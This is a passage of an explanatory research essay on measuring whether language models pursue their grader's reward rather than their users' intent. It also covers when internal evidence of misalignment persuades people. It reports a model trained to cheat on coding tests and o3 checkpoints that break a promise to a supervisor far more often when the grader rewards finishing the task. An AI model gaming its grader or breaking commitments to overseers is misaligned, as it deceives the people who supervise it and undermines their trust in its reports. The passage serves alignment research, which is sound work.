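A model's goal may be to do what its users and developers intend, or to satisfy its grader, the process that scores its answers in training. Both goals lead to the same actions as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these goals by changing what the model believes, without using its activations.

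They train two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one set, the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another, and in the other set these preferences are reversed. The documents never describe how models behave, so the copies cannot simply imitate them. Both copies then write code, and the researchers calculate:

Δ = logit R(grader prefers f, users prefer the alternative) − logit R(grader prefers the alternative, users prefer f)

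R is the share of answers that use style f, and logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)). A positive Δ means the model follows the grader's preference. The documents have to describe both preferences because, when the documents in earlier experiments described only one, models inferred that other people shared it.

To validate the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right target for all three. On three other sets of tasks, it identified the grader, by a small margin, as the target of the version trained to please users. The researchers think they had not trained this version strongly enough, which is plausible but leaves some doubt about the method. The method did better on a model that another group had trained to cheat on coding tests. On one style choice, that model's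 average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

They also studied checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it then needed to finish the work. A late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when, according to the documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, but only 9% when these preferences were reversed. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. In log-odds, the gap between the two conditions grew from 0.7 at the early checkpoint to 4.2 at the late one.

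This is more direct evidence about goals than any of the SAE results above, because the two hypotheses predict opposite choices and the model must choose. But the method also depends on the model's own concepts. If its concept of a grader differs from the one in the documents, the training may not change the belief that matters. A small effect could mean either that the model does not care about its grader or that it failed to apply what the documents taught.

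Internal predicates could help tell these apart. An investigator could look for a "grader" feature and check whether it is active when the altered model makes its choice. Højmark and colleagues cite related work on Claude Fable 5, in which Anthropic steered against the model's representation of the grader, which changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward.

### Convincing other people

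An investigator may find internal evidence of a dangerous goal in a model that has never visibly done anything wrong. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that such evidence, for example a deception probe that fires at suspicious moments, is unlikely to persuade people to take costly steps such as withdrawing the model. Even if the method had strong theoretical and experimental support, the evidence would have to rest at least partly on behaviour that many people can understand.

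This is a prediction about what will persuade people, and internal evidence could be correct without persuading anyone. But the audits above and Friedman and Duede's doubts about probes give people good reasons to be cautious. An outsider who hears that a feature is active cannot easily tell whether the investigator has named it correctly.

Redwood Research still sees several uses for internal methods. They could lead investigators to an input on which the model does something clearly harmful, or help determine whether a harmful act was deliberate. Developers who trust the evidence could also take less demanding precautions, such as monitoring the model more closely. And if a model's internal reasoning looked malicious and also predicted its behaviour well, the two together might be convincing.

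A goal hypothesis built from internal predicates can provide this kind of combined evidence. The investigator can translate it into external terms and publish a prediction, such as "the model will break its promise in this situation but not in that one". Others can then test the prediction without having to trust her reading of feature 17.

She also has to show that she did not search too hard for bad behaviour, because enough searching may make almost any model look misaligned. Distinguishing tests are less open to this objection because she picks situations where the hypotheses disagree, before she knows which one the model's behaviour will support. She should still report every situation she tried and every change she made to her predicates.

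The hardest case is a model that behaves well in every situation people can set up. Karvonen and colleagues see their negative result as a warning about cases like this, where no experiment can check the tools' output. If an internal method has not improved predictions that people can check, its readings alone are a weak basis for accusing a model that has passed every behavioural test.
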